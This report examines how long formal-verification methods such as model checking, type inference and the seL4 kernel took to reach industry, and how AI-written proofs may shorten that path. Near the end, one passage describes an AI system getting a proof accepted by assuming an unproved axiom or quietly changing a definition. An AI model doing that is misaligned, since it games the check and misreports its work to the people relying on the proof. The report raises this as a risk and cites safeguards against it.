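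NIO most likely ships an unverified multicore kernel. The best evidence is in Shen and colleagues' slides, although they don't state the configuration outright. Their tests found about 3,000 defects in SkyOS-M, only two of them in the kernel. One was in the multicore lock and the other in the signals that cores send to each other. A single-core kernel needs neither, so NIO must at least have tested a multicore version. Its engineers also put "a verified big-lock kernel" on their wish list. Another slide is headed "No Formal Verification Yet", although this may refer to the software that NIO wrote around the kernel.

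NIO may still have benefited from the proof. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean at least ten in a kernel of this size. NIO reported two, both in unverified code. The multicore kernel shares much of its source code with the verified one, so bugs that the proof removed are absent from both. But earlier users had also had years to find other bugs, so the proof alone doesn't explain the low count.

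The planned multicore proof may not help NIO unless NIO changes its design. The proof covers a "multikernel", in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel and needs no lock. Researchers at UNSW found that the big lock can add around 50% overhead to critical operations. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proof for the third quarter of 2028.

Mixed-criticality support, which lets important and unimportant programs share a processor safely, is further along. It gives each program a strict time budget, so a network driver limited to, say, 2 microseconds in every 10 can interrupt a safety-critical program without making it late. Heiser described the kernel version with this support as unverified in March 2026. By the end of July, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the company Proofcraft had proved that version functionally correct on RISC-V processors,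 but not yet on 64-bit Arm. Qu listed RISC-V among NIO's future options in 2024, so the new proof probably doesn't apply to the cars NIO was selling then.

In 2026 the foundation released seL4 17.0.0, which fixed problems in unverified configurations and included security-relevant changes. Its developers also audited the parts of verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported a number of the problems.

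### Dating the two phases

The project began in about 2004.

| Event | Date | Years since project start | Years since the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional-correctness proof | July 2009 | 5 | 0 |
| Open-source release | July 2014 | 10 | 5 |
| Helicopter flight under attack | February 2017 | 13 | 8 |
| Defence communication device in use | By April 2024 | At most 20 | At most 15 |
| ONVO L60 in mass production | September 2024 | 20 | 15 |

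The research phase for seL4 lasted about five years, not counting the decades of work on proof assistants that made the project possible. A UCLA team had tried to verify a kernel in the 1970s, when computer support for proofs was still rudimentary, and completed 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs. The seL4 proof came more than 30 years after that attempt.

If a demonstration on a real aircraft counts, the helicopter is the best candidate for first industrial use, eight years after the proof. Otherwise, the first commercial product with a firm date is the ONVO L60, 15 years after the proof. If only products running a verified configuration count, the L60 probably doesn't qualify, and the date of first commercial use is unknown. Routine use is harder to claim even now, because most teams have needed specialists to build on seL4. The uptake phase had therefore lasted 17 years by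 2026 and was not clearly over.

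## What do the four delays show when they are put side by side?

Abstract interpretation took about 32 years from first publication to routine use, model checking about 22 and Hindley–Milner type inference about 35. The seL4 kernel had not reached routine use by 2026, 22 years after the project began. The totals are broadly similar, but the delays came at different stages. Researchers needed 26 years to make abstract interpretation precise enough for aircraft software, whereas the seL4 proof took five years and most of the delay has come since.

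| | Abstract interpretation | Model checking | Hindley–Milner type inference | seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | 1977 | 1981 | 1969 | 2004 (project start) |
| First working tool | 2003 | 1990 | 1985 | 2009 |
| First industrial use | 2004 | 1989 | 1996 at the latest | 2017 |
| Routine use | About 2009 | About 2003 | 2004 | Not yet |
| Majority use | No evidence | No evidence | Not for the complete system | Not yet |
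| Research phase | 26 years | 9 years | 16 years | 5 years |
| Uptake phase | 6 years | 13 years | 19 years | 17 years so far |
| Both phases | 32 years | 22 years | 35 years | 22 years so far |

Several entries depend on a judgement. Model checking's first industrial use comes a year before its first working tool because the 1989 project depended on an expert's help. The 2017 date for seL4 is when the helicopter demonstration took place, and the 2004 date for type inference is when Java added generics.

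### How the ranking changes with the starting date

Three of the four histories have a second plausible starting date. The history of model checking could start with Pnueli's 1977 paper on temporal logic, that of type inference with Milner's 1978 paper, and that of seL4 with the finished proof.

| Case | Earlier start | Years to routine use | Later start | Years to routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
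| Hindley–Milner type inference | 1969 | 35 | 1978 | 26 |
| Abstract interpretation | 1977 | 32 | 1977 | 32 |
| Model checking | 1977 | 26 | 1981 | 22 |
| seL4 | 2004 | 22 so far | 2009 | 17 so far |

Type inference took longest when measured from the earlier starting dates, but abstract interpretation took longest when measured from the later ones. Counting type inference from Milner and model checking from Pnueli gives a tie at 26 years. Even type inference's lead from the earlier dates would disappear if abstract interpretation were counted from 1973, where Patrick Cousot begins his own history of it. Its delay would then be 36 years, one more than type inference's.

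Nobody can yet say where seL4 belongs in either ranking. Its delay, counted from 2004, is already as long as model checking's was from 1981. The other delays depend just as much on the choice of end date. Type inference took 49 years from Hindley's paper if the end date is the introduction of Java's var, and abstract interpretation took 41 years on a cautious reading of the Airbus evidence.

The order of the four cases by length of research phase is nearly the reverse of their order by length of uptake phase. Abstract interpretation had by far the longest research phase and the shortest uptake phase, while seL4 had the shortest research phase and is still not in routine use after 17 years. Long research may help to make uptake quicker, since the Astrée team went on refining its analyser until it met the demands of one particular customer. But part of the pattern is arithmetic, because any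 change to the date of the first working tool lengthens one phase and shortens the other by the same amount. If the general-purpose analysers of the late 1990s count as the first working tools, abstract interpretation had a research phase of about 21 years and an uptake phase of about 11, which is close to model checking's 13. Type inference doesn't fit the pattern, because both its phases were long.

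### Why the four cases cannot give an average

The three completed delays average about 30 years when measured from the dates in the first table, or 27 from the later starting dates. Neither average is a good estimate of how long a new formal method will take to reach industry.

One reason is that all four ideas succeeded, at least in reaching a real product. The kernel that UCLA researchers tried to verify in the 1970s has no adoption lag, because they never finished the proofs. In *The benefits from publicly funded research*, Martin and Tang (2007) likewise complain that case studies of innovation mostly trace successes and ignore failures.

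Medicine gives some idea of how much this can matter, because researchers there have followed promising discoveries forwards as well as tracing successful treatments back. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites work by Contopoulos-Ioannidis on influential basic-science papers that had clear potential for treating or preventing disease. Only 25% of those papers had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. Where a discovery did lead to a highly cited study in humans, the median wait was 24 years. That median leaves out the discoveries that never got that far, so it doesn't show how long a typical promising discovery takes.

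Selection can also make lags look too long. People who write about slow adoption would probably pass over a formal method that went from paper to product in three years. The four cases could therefore be slower or faster than the field as a whole.

A separate problem is that ideas not yet in routine use have no end date. Statisticians call such observations censored. Leaving seL4 out of an average would ignore the 17 years its uptake phase has already lasted. Treating 2026 as the year it reached routine use would be worse, because that has not happened.

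Censoring also distorts comparisons between old and new ideas. Suppose that half of all ideas take 10 years to reach routine use and the other half take 30, and that this never changes. By 2026, every idea published in 1980 is in use, with a mean lag of 20 years. Ideas published in 2010 can show a lag of at most 16 years by then, so only the fast half are in use, with a mean lag of 10 years. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that adoption had become twice as fast.

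### Three adopted ideas and two still waiting

An invented example shows how much the method of calculation can change the answer. In it, engineers adopted three ideas 10, 20 and 30 years after publication, and have not yet adopted two others, published 15 and 35 years ago.

The mean delay for the three adopted ideas is 20 years, and so is the median. If we count the two ideas not yet adopted as though engineers had adopted them today, the mean for all five rises only to 22 years.

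A survival estimate includes each idea still waiting to be adopted, for as long as it has been observed. Medical researchers use the same method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. At each adoption, it calculates the fraction of ideas observed for that long that were still waiting afterwards, and it multiplies these fractions together.

| Years since publication | Ideas still under observation and waiting | Adopted at this point | Estimated share still waiting |
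|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |

The row for 20 years includes only three ideas because engineers had already adopted one and another is only 15 years old. The estimated share still waiting first falls below half at 30 years, so the median lag is 30 years instead of 20. The mean can't be calculated exactly because an estimated 27% of ideas are still waiting when the observations stop at year 35. If engineers adopted all of those ideas that year, the mean would be 24.7 years, so it must be at least that long.

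The estimate assumes that the 15-year-old idea has the same prospects as the others had at that age. If it has already failed and its inventors have given up, the estimate is too optimistic. The method also can't correct for ideas missing from the records. If the historian forgot two ideas that engineers have ignored for 40 years, adding them would raise the share still waiting after 30 years from 27% to 51%. The median would then no longer be 30 years, and it couldn't be determined from the data. In this example, leaving out the two ideas distorts the result more than the choice of formula does.

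A survival estimate based on the four real histories, one of which is unfinished, would be possible but of little use. A useful estimate would need a list of formal methods drawn up when they were first published, before anyone knew which would succeed.

### Mansfield's seven years

Lags are much shorter in studies of industry as a whole. In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1991) surveyed research executives at a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries. The executives estimated that, without recent academic research, about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have come at least a year later.

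For these innovations, the mean lag from the academic finding to the first commercial introduction was 7.0 years. It ranged from 4.2 years for instruments to 9.8 for metals, and was 7.0 for information processing. After accounting for the difference between metals and the other industries, each extra $10 billion in a firm's annual sales was associated with a lag about 3.8 years longer.

Mansfield's seven years is far below any of the totals for formal methods, mainly because he counted from the last finding when an innovation depended on several. By that measure, Astrée would have taken six years, from the specialised techniques of 2003 to its commercial release in 2009, rather than the 32 years from the 1977 theory. The model checker FormalCheck, released in 1998, would have taken eight years if symbolic model checking was the last finding it needed, compared with 17 from the first paper.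 Both delays would then be close to Mansfield's figure.

Mansfield also counted only research from the 15 years before a product appeared, so no lag in his sample could be longer than that. He knew this was restrictive, particularly for drugs, and chose it to keep his estimate of the economic return cautious. The limit may not have shortened the mean much, because an earlier survey of innovations from 1953 to 1973 had no such limit and found a mean of 7.2 years. Mansfield warned, however, that the two data sets were not comparable in many respects. Both surveys started from innovations that firms had introduced, so neither covered research that firms never used.

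### Counting papers instead of following ideas

Economists can avoid selecting only successful ideas by studying the whole output of a science. *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth* (Adams, 1990) does this with American data for 1949 to 1983. *Academic Science, Industrial R&D, and the Growth of Inputs* (Adams and Sveikauskas, 1993) reuses Adams's measure of knowledge and explains how it works.

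Adams took yearly counts of scientific papers from the main abstracting journals in each field, most going back to the early twentieth century. He added them up into a stock of knowledge, with older papers gradually losing value. To estimate how much of that stock an industry could use, he weighted each field by how many of its scientists the industry employed. An industry with many chemists therefore drew mostly on chemistry.

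Adams and Sveikauskas then compared the papers with the later growth of labour, equipment and other inputs in about 15 manufacturing industries. The relationship was strongest 5 to 10 years after publication for computer science and engineering, and 20 to 30 years after for basic sciences such as chemistry and physics.

These figures include the influence of every paper, useful or not, so they avoid the bias towards successes, but they cannot give the lag of any particular idea. If an industry grows five years after a wave of computing papers, the graduates who wrote the papers may have contributed more to that growth than the papers' contents did. The two economists also chose the lags by trying several and keeping those that fitted best, which makes the ranges look more precise than they are. On this evidence, computer science as a whole affected industry sooner than basic science did,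 but abstract interpretation and type inference, which began as mathematics and logic, had lags more like those of physics.

### The seventeen years of medicine

Writers on medicine often repeat that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found that few were comparable. Three sources had arrived at 17 years by different routes:

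- Balas and Bohen measured the time from original research to implementation by adding up results from separate studies of each stage.
- Grant and colleagues traced papers about the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations. The five advances they studied took between 13 and 21 years, and three of them took 17.
- Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time from discovering a drug to selling it.

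Balas and Bohen's total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years, because one of the studies they added up reported a range of 6 to 13 years. Theirs was the only study in the review that measured the delay up to use in practice. Many of the others stopped at a publication, a clinical guideline or official approval. Guidelines are a poor substitute for use, since doctors may ignore them for years or may adopt a treatment before any guideline recommends it. In one case, doctors widely gave heart-attack patients lidocaine as a preventive drug for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

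Morris and colleagues were surprised that different questions kept producing the same answer. They suggest that long lags are hard to measure because citation indexes, other records and people's memories go back only so far. That limits how long the estimates can be and brings their averages closer together.

Redwine and Riddle also found a mean of 17 years for software technologies, but they measured between a different pair of events. The match with medicine is probably a coincidence, though the same ceiling may have affected their study. Very few software ideas were 35 years old in 1985, so no study then could have found many lags as long as the one for type inference.

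Individual cases also vary widely around the average. In one study in the review, the time from the first description of a treatment or technique to its first specific use ranged from 0 to 221 years for the middle half of cases. Differences between specialities are smaller but still large. Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact* reports mean lags of about 12 years for clinical medicine and 19 for dentistry. Those figures come from an assessment that accepted only impact from a fixed period.

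### What base rates can support

The four histories give a rough base rate, meaning how long comparable methods took to reach routine use, and it is most useful for checking plans. None of the four reached routine use less than 22 years after its main starting date. Anyone who expects a newly published method to be in routine use within five years would need to explain why it will get there more than four times as fast as model checking did.

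The base rate is less discouraging for methods that already have a working tool. Airbus was using Astrée about a year after the A340 proof, and routine use followed about five years later. Specialists may therefore benefit long before ordinary engineers do, so a funder needs to know which group a forecast refers to.

These four cases were not chosen at random, and they are too few to rule out that a minority of formal methods reach routine use quickly. If one method in five did so within 20 years, a random sample of four would still include none of them 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Even if half of all methods were that fast, the sample would include none about 6% of the time.

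For a funder, a rough estimate of the lag is better than none, because the value of research depends heavily on when its benefits arrive. Morris and colleagues give an example from British research on heart disease. The health gains alone returned 9% a year with a lag of 17 years, 13% with a lag of 10 years and 6% with a lag of 25. In this case, an error of a few years in the lag would change the return but would not make the investment worthless. Such an error matters more for a programme with a deadline, because a benefit that arrives too late may be worth nothing.

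### Are the lags getting shorter?

The evidence on whether the lag has shortened is mixed, and little of it is recent. Mansfield repeated his survey for innovations introduced between 1986 and 1994. AcaWiki's summary of the follow-up, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, reports a sample of 77 major firms and a significantly shorter lag. Both surveys used the same 15-year limit, so the cut-off is unlikely to explain the decrease. In energy research, however, *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* reports that the average time between a scientific publication and its use in a clean-energy patent has risen since the 1980s, from about five years to about eight.

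In August 2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, even though an extra copy costs nothing to make. He was counting from a solidly engineered product, so his estimate leaves out the research phase. The estimate is a judgement from experience rather than a measurement, but it does not support the idea that software now spreads much faster than it used to.

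The research phases of the four formal methods did not get steadily shorter over time if they are counted from comparable starting points. They lasted 16 and 26 years for the ideas of 1969 and 1977, nine for model checking and five for seL4, but the seL4 figure is counted from the start of a project and the others from the start of an idea. Counted from the UCLA attempt of the 1970s, a verified kernel took more than 30 years.

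The fastest recent case comes from medicine. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined in 2020 how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But researchers had been studying messenger RNA, the key ingredient of some of those vaccines, as a possible medicine since about 1990, so the lag measured from that work was about 30 years.

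## Why were the delays long, and what shortened them in the faster cases?

Tools that could handle industrial problems took a long time to build, mostly because algorithms were weak and computers were slow. Once such tools existed, the main obstacles were poor support for them, a shortage of people who could use them and the difficulty of writing specifications. A few projects got a verification tool or verified code into wide use within about six years of starting, mostly by choosing problems where these obstacles were small.

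### What experts and practitioners blame

In June 2020 Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol invited 170 prominent specialists to answer 30 questions for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, and 130 did. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analyses 29 of 30 interviews with people experienced in proving that programs meet their specifications. A dash in the table means the study gives no comparable count.

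| Obstacle | Experts who chose it (of 130) | Practitioners who raised it (of 29) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers lack the necessary expertise | 71.5% | 19 |
| Tools are limited, immature or poorly maintained | 66.9% | 13 |
| Methods do not fit into the design process | 66.9% | – |
| Methods are hard to learn | 63.8% | 12 |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% | – |
| Companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% | – |
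| Methods do not fit into standard certification | 46.9% | – |
| Costs are too high for the benefit | 26.9% | 10 |
| Requirements are hard to express formally | Not offered | 7 |

The two columns measure different things, because the experts could tick up to 12 answers on a list and the practitioners talked freely. A low count among the practitioners may only mean that a subject didn't come up. Both groups also had a stake in the answer. Most of the experts had made their careers in formal methods, and 17 of the 30 practitioners helped to develop tools they used. While 71.5% of the experts blamed engineers' lack of training, only 7.7% agreed that formal methods focus on the wrong problems. Neither study sought out engineers who had considered a formal method and turned it down.

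A broader survey, *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018), supports this. The 216 professionals surveyed in Europe and North America tended to find formal methods useful but hard to use, and named scalability, skills and education among the main challenges. The findings agree with those of a British survey from 1993, so the complaints had lasted at least 25 years.

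### Weak algorithms and slow computers

The case histories are better evidence than the surveys that the tools' insufficient capacity caused delays. Airbus had to wait until 2003 for sufficiently precise techniques, and model checkers needed decision diagrams before they could handle typical parts of a chip. Garavel and colleagues did not list insufficient capacity as a separate obstacle, but 70% of the experts they surveyed called more efficient algorithms an urgent research priority, the most common answer.

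Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues collected data on 62 industrial projects for *Formal Methods* (2009). They estimate that desktop computers became perhaps 10,000 times more powerful over the two decades these projects covered. The share of projects using model checking rose from 13% in the 1990s to 51% in the 2000s, while the use of proof did not change significantly. Faster computers would have this effect, since model checking depends mainly on computing power and proof depends more on people. But they found many of the projects through their own contacts and heard from few model-checking specialists, so the rise may partly reflect who responded to the survey.

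Two Paris railway systems are a closer comparison. Engineers wrote the safety-critical software for both in B, a method of developing a program in steps and proving each step correct.

| | Métro Line 14 (1998) | Roissy airport shuttle (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs required | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proofs that needed human help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Human effort on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

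The later system needed 57% more proofs but about a third less human effort. Much of that reduction probably came from better tools, though the engineers may also have learned to write programs that were easier to prove.

People can also go on believing that formal methods cost too much after the tools have improved. In the 1990s the developers of Mondex, a smart card for electronic cash, had a 200-page security proof written by hand because they thought a computer-checked one would cost too much. Eight research groups returned to the problem in 2006. *Verification and Formal Methods* (2009), an earlier draft of the survey by Woodcock and colleagues, puts the cost of mechanising the original proofs at 10% of the original development cost and judges that the developers had been too cautious.

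### Unsupported tools and scarce expertise

A lack of commercially supported tools came up in about a quarter of the 62 projects. Experts in the 2020 survey disagreed about who should supply these tools. Of those experts, 36.2% thought public researchers should build only prototypes and leave finished products to industry, while 38.5% thought the market was too small for most companies, so universities should do the work. In many of the comments, experts added that universities reward new results but give little credit or money for maintaining software.

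Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes how the avionics company Rockwell Collins used a model checker on a program that decides which flight information appears on which cockpit display. At first, translating the design into the model checker's language took a good deal of manual work each time. Miller's group gradually automated the translation until it took only minutes. The engineers then began writing their own properties, and by the end of the project they were checking them after every design change. They checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. The method and the product stayed the same, so the better tool is the most likely reason the engineers took up model checking.

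The need for expertise also becomes less of an obstacle with practice. Rockwell Collins spent 308 hours per instruction verifying the microcode of its first processor and about 38 on its second. Experience explains only part of this eightfold fall, because the company had designed the second processor to be easy to verify. The 308 hours also come from dividing the time spent on the whole first project, including specifications for 108 instructions, by the 11 instructions that the team proved correct. The proofs alone took about 73 hours each. Still, by the second project the designers knew enough to write the specifications themselves, so no outside expert had to learn how the processor worked.

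A company gets these savings only if it attempts a second project. *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, reviewed the same 62 projects and named the step from first to second use as a remaining challenge. At AT&T, for example, a development group built a successful chip with Kurshan's model checker but declined to use it again.

How much expertise a team needs depends on whether it only writes formal specifications or also proves things about them. FeliCa Networks, a Japanese company, used the specification language VDM++ to develop software for a chip that turns mobile phones into electronic purses and travel tickets. None of the 50 to 60 people on the project already knew the language. After some training, and with help from a consultant, they found 440 defects in the requirements and specifications, 278 of them as a direct result of using VDM++.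 But they checked their specification with reviews and tests, not proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) disputes a well-known argument that formal methods don't require highly trained mathematicians. Its objection is that the argument is mainly about writing specifications, while many methods also require proofs.

### Missing specifications and changing code

Stating what to prove can take even specialists a long time. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes expert mathematicians taking a month just to translate the statement of one theorem into the language of the proof assistant Lean. Software projects may also lack settled requirements. Eleven of the 29 practitioners told Brugger and colleagues that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or of little use without them.

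The Mondex specialists had little trouble formalising the card's detailed design, for which documents already existed. They found it much harder to write a short, abstract statement of what security meant for the card and to prove that the design satisfied it. On a signalling system for the Paris RER, a regional railway, the engineers who knew the requirements could not read the formal specification, so the verifiers had to write them a version in French.

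A specification and its proof also have to be updated as the code changes, a problem that 12 of the 29 practitioners raised. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* points out that a small change to a program may force a large change to its proof, which conflicts with the common practice of releasing software in small, frequent updates. Brugger and colleagues report a consensus that verification should concentrate on "frozen" code, advice that suits a cryptographic function much better than a shopping website.

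The need to write specifications is a weaker explanation for the slow spread of abstract interpretation and type inference, which both took more than 30 years. Astrée looks for behavior that would be an error in any program, and type inference requires programmers to write at most a few types.

### Certification and the cost of failure

Certification matters in some industries, but it can't be the main cause of long delays in general. Java was slow to add type inference even though its designers didn't need a regulator's permission. Woodcock and colleagues found that certification standards applied to only 30% of the projects they surveyed. Where standards do apply, they sometimes create demand for formal methods. Mondex's developers wanted a security certificate that required a formal proof, and the US National Security Agency certified a later Rockwell Collins processor largely on the basis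 of such a proof. Airbus started using Astrée years before aviation's official supplement on formal methods, DO-333, was published.

A low cost of failure has probably discouraged far more companies. Of the 29 practitioners, 22 said that whether verification is worthwhile depends partly on how critical the software is. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) cites an estimate that a flaw costs 30 times as much to fix after production as during design. The figure must vary widely, since a web company can often correct a mistake within hours while a chip maker may have to replace the chips. Some experts in the 2020 survey saw virtually no gap between research and practice in hardware companies. The high cost of failure could explain this, although circuits are also easier to check automatically than most software.

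Managers seldom have good figures for the benefits either. In the survey by Woodcock and colleagues, respondents reported lower costs for 37% of projects and higher costs for 7%, and they reported no effect or had no data for the other 56%. They reported better quality for 92%, but people whose projects had failed were less likely to respond.

### Five faster transfers

The table gives two lags for each of five faster cases. The first runs from an older idea the project depended on, and the second from the start of the project. The project start dates are approximate.

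| Case | Older idea | Project starts | In use | Years from older idea | Years from project start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAM in Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier | Model checking, 1981 | 2000 | 2006 | 25 | 6 |
| Infer at Facebook | Separation logic, 2001 | 2009 | 2014 | 13 | 5 |
| HACL* in Firefox | Hoare's program proofs, 1969 | 2016 | 2017 | 48 | 1 |
| Fiat Cryptography in Chrome | The proof assistant Coq, 1984 | 2016 | 2018 | 34 | 2 |
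| Cedar at Amazon | Hoare's program proofs, 1969 | With the product | 2023 | 54 | 0 |

**SLAM** checks whether device drivers follow the rules for using Windows. Suppose a driver must release every lock it acquires, and that it acquires a lock if n is above zero and later releases it under the same condition. SLAM first builds a simplified program that ignores n. A model checker finds a path in it that acquires the lock and never releases it. SLAM then determines that no value of n would allow this path in the real driver, changes the simplified program to track whether n is above zero, and repeats the check, which now finds no violation. Woodcock and colleagues report that SLAM found many bugs in Windows drivers. Microsoft researchers developed it, and the company distributed it to driver developers as part of a kit they already used.

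**Infer** looks for memory errors in programs. It uses separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2001 as an extension of Hoare's method. In Hoare's notation, {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the command C runs, Q is true afterwards. The central rule of separation logic is that

if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

where P ∗ R means that P and R describe separate parts of memory, and C must not change any variable that R mentions. If a function deletes one list, for example, an analyser can conclude that a separate list is unharmed without examining it. An analyser can therefore study each function on its own, and after a change it needs to re-examine only the functions that the change could affect. In 2009 researchers published a way to work out automatically which memory a function needs. Facebook bought their start-up, Monoidics, in 2013,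 and its engineers were using Infer on the company's mobile apps the following year.

How Infer delivered its results mattered as much as the logic. According to O'Hearn, Facebook's programmers fixed almost none of the bugs when they received them in a list produced overnight, but fixed about 70% when the reports appeared as comments on code they had just submitted for review. The analysis was essentially the same in both cases, so this is unusually direct evidence that a poor fit with programmers' workflow can delay the adoption of a tool that already works. However, the deployed version of Infer finds bugs and does not guarantee that a program has none.

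**HACL*** is a library of cryptographic functions with computer-checked proofs, built by researchers at Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria. In November 2017 Firefox began using its code for Curve25519, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. A paper describing the library was published the same year, but the library is written in F*, a programming language that dates from 2011 and relies on an automatic solver from 2008.

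**Fiat Cryptography**, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, generates the arithmetic code that such methods need, along with a proof that it is correct. Specialists had previously written much of this code by hand for each method and type of processor. Google added the generated code to BoringSSL, Chrome's cryptographic library, in late 2017 and was shipping it in the browser by early 2018.

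Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what, such as which employees may open a file. Amazon's engineers wrote a formal model of it and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. They released Cedar as open-source software in May 2023. The proofs cover the model rather than the faster program that customers run. Amazon checks the program against the model by running both on the same randomly generated inputs and comparing their answers, which is testing rather than proof.

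Among the faster cases, only Infer took a fairly young idea into routine use quickly. That took 13 years, compared with 22 for model checking, so the delays in the four main histories are not a lower limit. In the others, only the final tool or product was new, and it drew on at least 25 years of earlier research.

### What the fast cases have in common

HACL* and Fiat Cryptography replaced small components behind fixed interfaces. The rest of Firefox could call the new Curve25519 function just as it had called the old one, and public standards already defined the correct output. Such functions rarely change, so their proofs seldom need repair. seL4 is also small, but a company that adopts it must build or replace much of the software around it.

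None of the five required ordinary users to write a proof or a specification. Microsoft supplied the rules for drivers, and Infer checks for behavior that would be a bug in nearly any program. Firefox and Chrome users did not have to do anything. Driver developers did have to run a new tool and read its reports, which may help explain why SLAM took longest.

In each case the researchers also worked for the adopter or closely with its engineers, and a single organisation could decide to use the result. These conditions are not enough by themselves. Kurshan worked inside AT&T but went years without support there, whereas Facebook had bought the company that developed Infer in order to use its work.

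Several of the projects also offered less than a full proof of the product. SLAM checks particular rules, Infer may miss errors, and Cedar's proofs cover a model of the product. A funder who wants complete guarantees for large systems should not expect them to spread as fast as these five projects did, all of which were successes.

### Does adoption need a disaster?

The Pentium bug and the Ariane 5 explosion encouraged companies to try formal methods, but several adopters had other reasons, so a costly failure is not the only thing that can persuade an industry to change.

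In 1986 the British chip maker Inmos began designing the floating-point unit of a new processor by conventional means. Its engineers realised that testing would take months, so they started a formal development alongside the conventional one. The formal version was ready at least three months earlier, and each month of delay would have cost an estimated $1 million. Users later found two bugs in the unit's microcode. One came from a translation program and the other from a manual change, both introduced after the stage that the formal work covered. Inmos started this project eight years before the public learned of the Pentium's division error.

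Several of the projects, including Infer and Cedar, were not responses to a famous disaster. The operator of the Paris RER, which received its verified signalling system in 1989, wanted 25% more traffic on the line without reducing safety. The backers of Mondex feared that criminals would counterfeit electronic money, but nobody had yet done so. FeliCa Networks wanted better specifications for a new generation of chips. HACL* and Fiat Cryptography are less clear cases, because the Heartbleed bug had exposed private data from many web servers in 2014 and increased interest in safer cryptographic software.

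These cases show that companies can adopt formal methods without a disaster, even if they do not always publish their real motives. Inmos, the RER's operator and Mondex's backers could each foresee a large, specific loss or a gain that they could not safely get otherwise. A disaster makes such a loss easier to imagine, but it can bring adoption forward only if a usable tool is ready. Airbus had to wait seven years after the Ariane 5 explosion for such a tool.

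## How much does AI shorten the path from proof research to use?

In 2026, AI systems took days or weeks to write proofs that experts had expected to take years. Most of this speed-up is in writing proofs, which is only one part of the research phase of the adoption lag. AI may also shorten the uptake phase, because it can prove things about programs that people already use, but the evidence for that is only a few months old.

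### Why an unreliable author can write a reliable proof

Language models make mistakes, and in most kinds of work a person has to look for them, but a proof assistant checks proofs automatically. Its kernel, a small program, tests every step against the rules of logic, no matter who or what wrote the proof. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore calls writing proofs one of the best applications of language models. A nonsensical proof does no harm, because the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again.

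If a model can prove a lemma (an intermediate theorem) in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. The real chance is lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Without a checker, somebody would have to read all 100 attempts to find the few that work.

Long proofs need the checker even more. If a proof has 30,000 lemmas and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 11 trillion.

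A rejected attempt also produces an error message, which the model can use to repair the proof. The verifier built into the programming language Dafny, for example, finds many proofs unaided but often needs hints, such as a condition that stays true on every round of a loop. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes a tool in which a language model adds these hints, because most software developers have never learned the logic behind them.

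Take a program that sets i and s to 0 and then, for as long as i is below n, adds 1 to i and adds the new i to s. The specification is that s must end up equal to n(n + 1)/2. The exchange between an AI system and the verifier might go like this:

1. The AI submits the program without hints. The verifier reports that it cannot prove the final value of s.
2. The AI proposes that s = i(i + 1)/2 on every round. This is true at the start, when both sides are 0, and each round preserves it, because i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. The verifier still reports an error. The loop ends when i is at least n, but the specification needs i to be exactly n.
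3. The AI adds the condition i ≤ n, which solves that problem. The verifier now reports that the new condition may be false at the start, because n could be negative.
4. This time the specification is at fault. If n is −2, the loop never runs and s stays at 0, while the formula gives 1. Once somebody adds the requirement that n is at least 0, the verifier accepts the proof.

Letting the AI make that last change on its own would be risky. It could have required n to be exactly 0, and the verifier would have accepted a proof about a nearly useless program. An AI system can also get a proof accepted by assuming an unproved axiom or by changing a definition without reporting it. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends storing the theorem statements separately and using two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to confirm that the finished proofs establish exactly those statements.

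### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to write a proof of the theorem in Lean, which mathematicians expected to take years. He held a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

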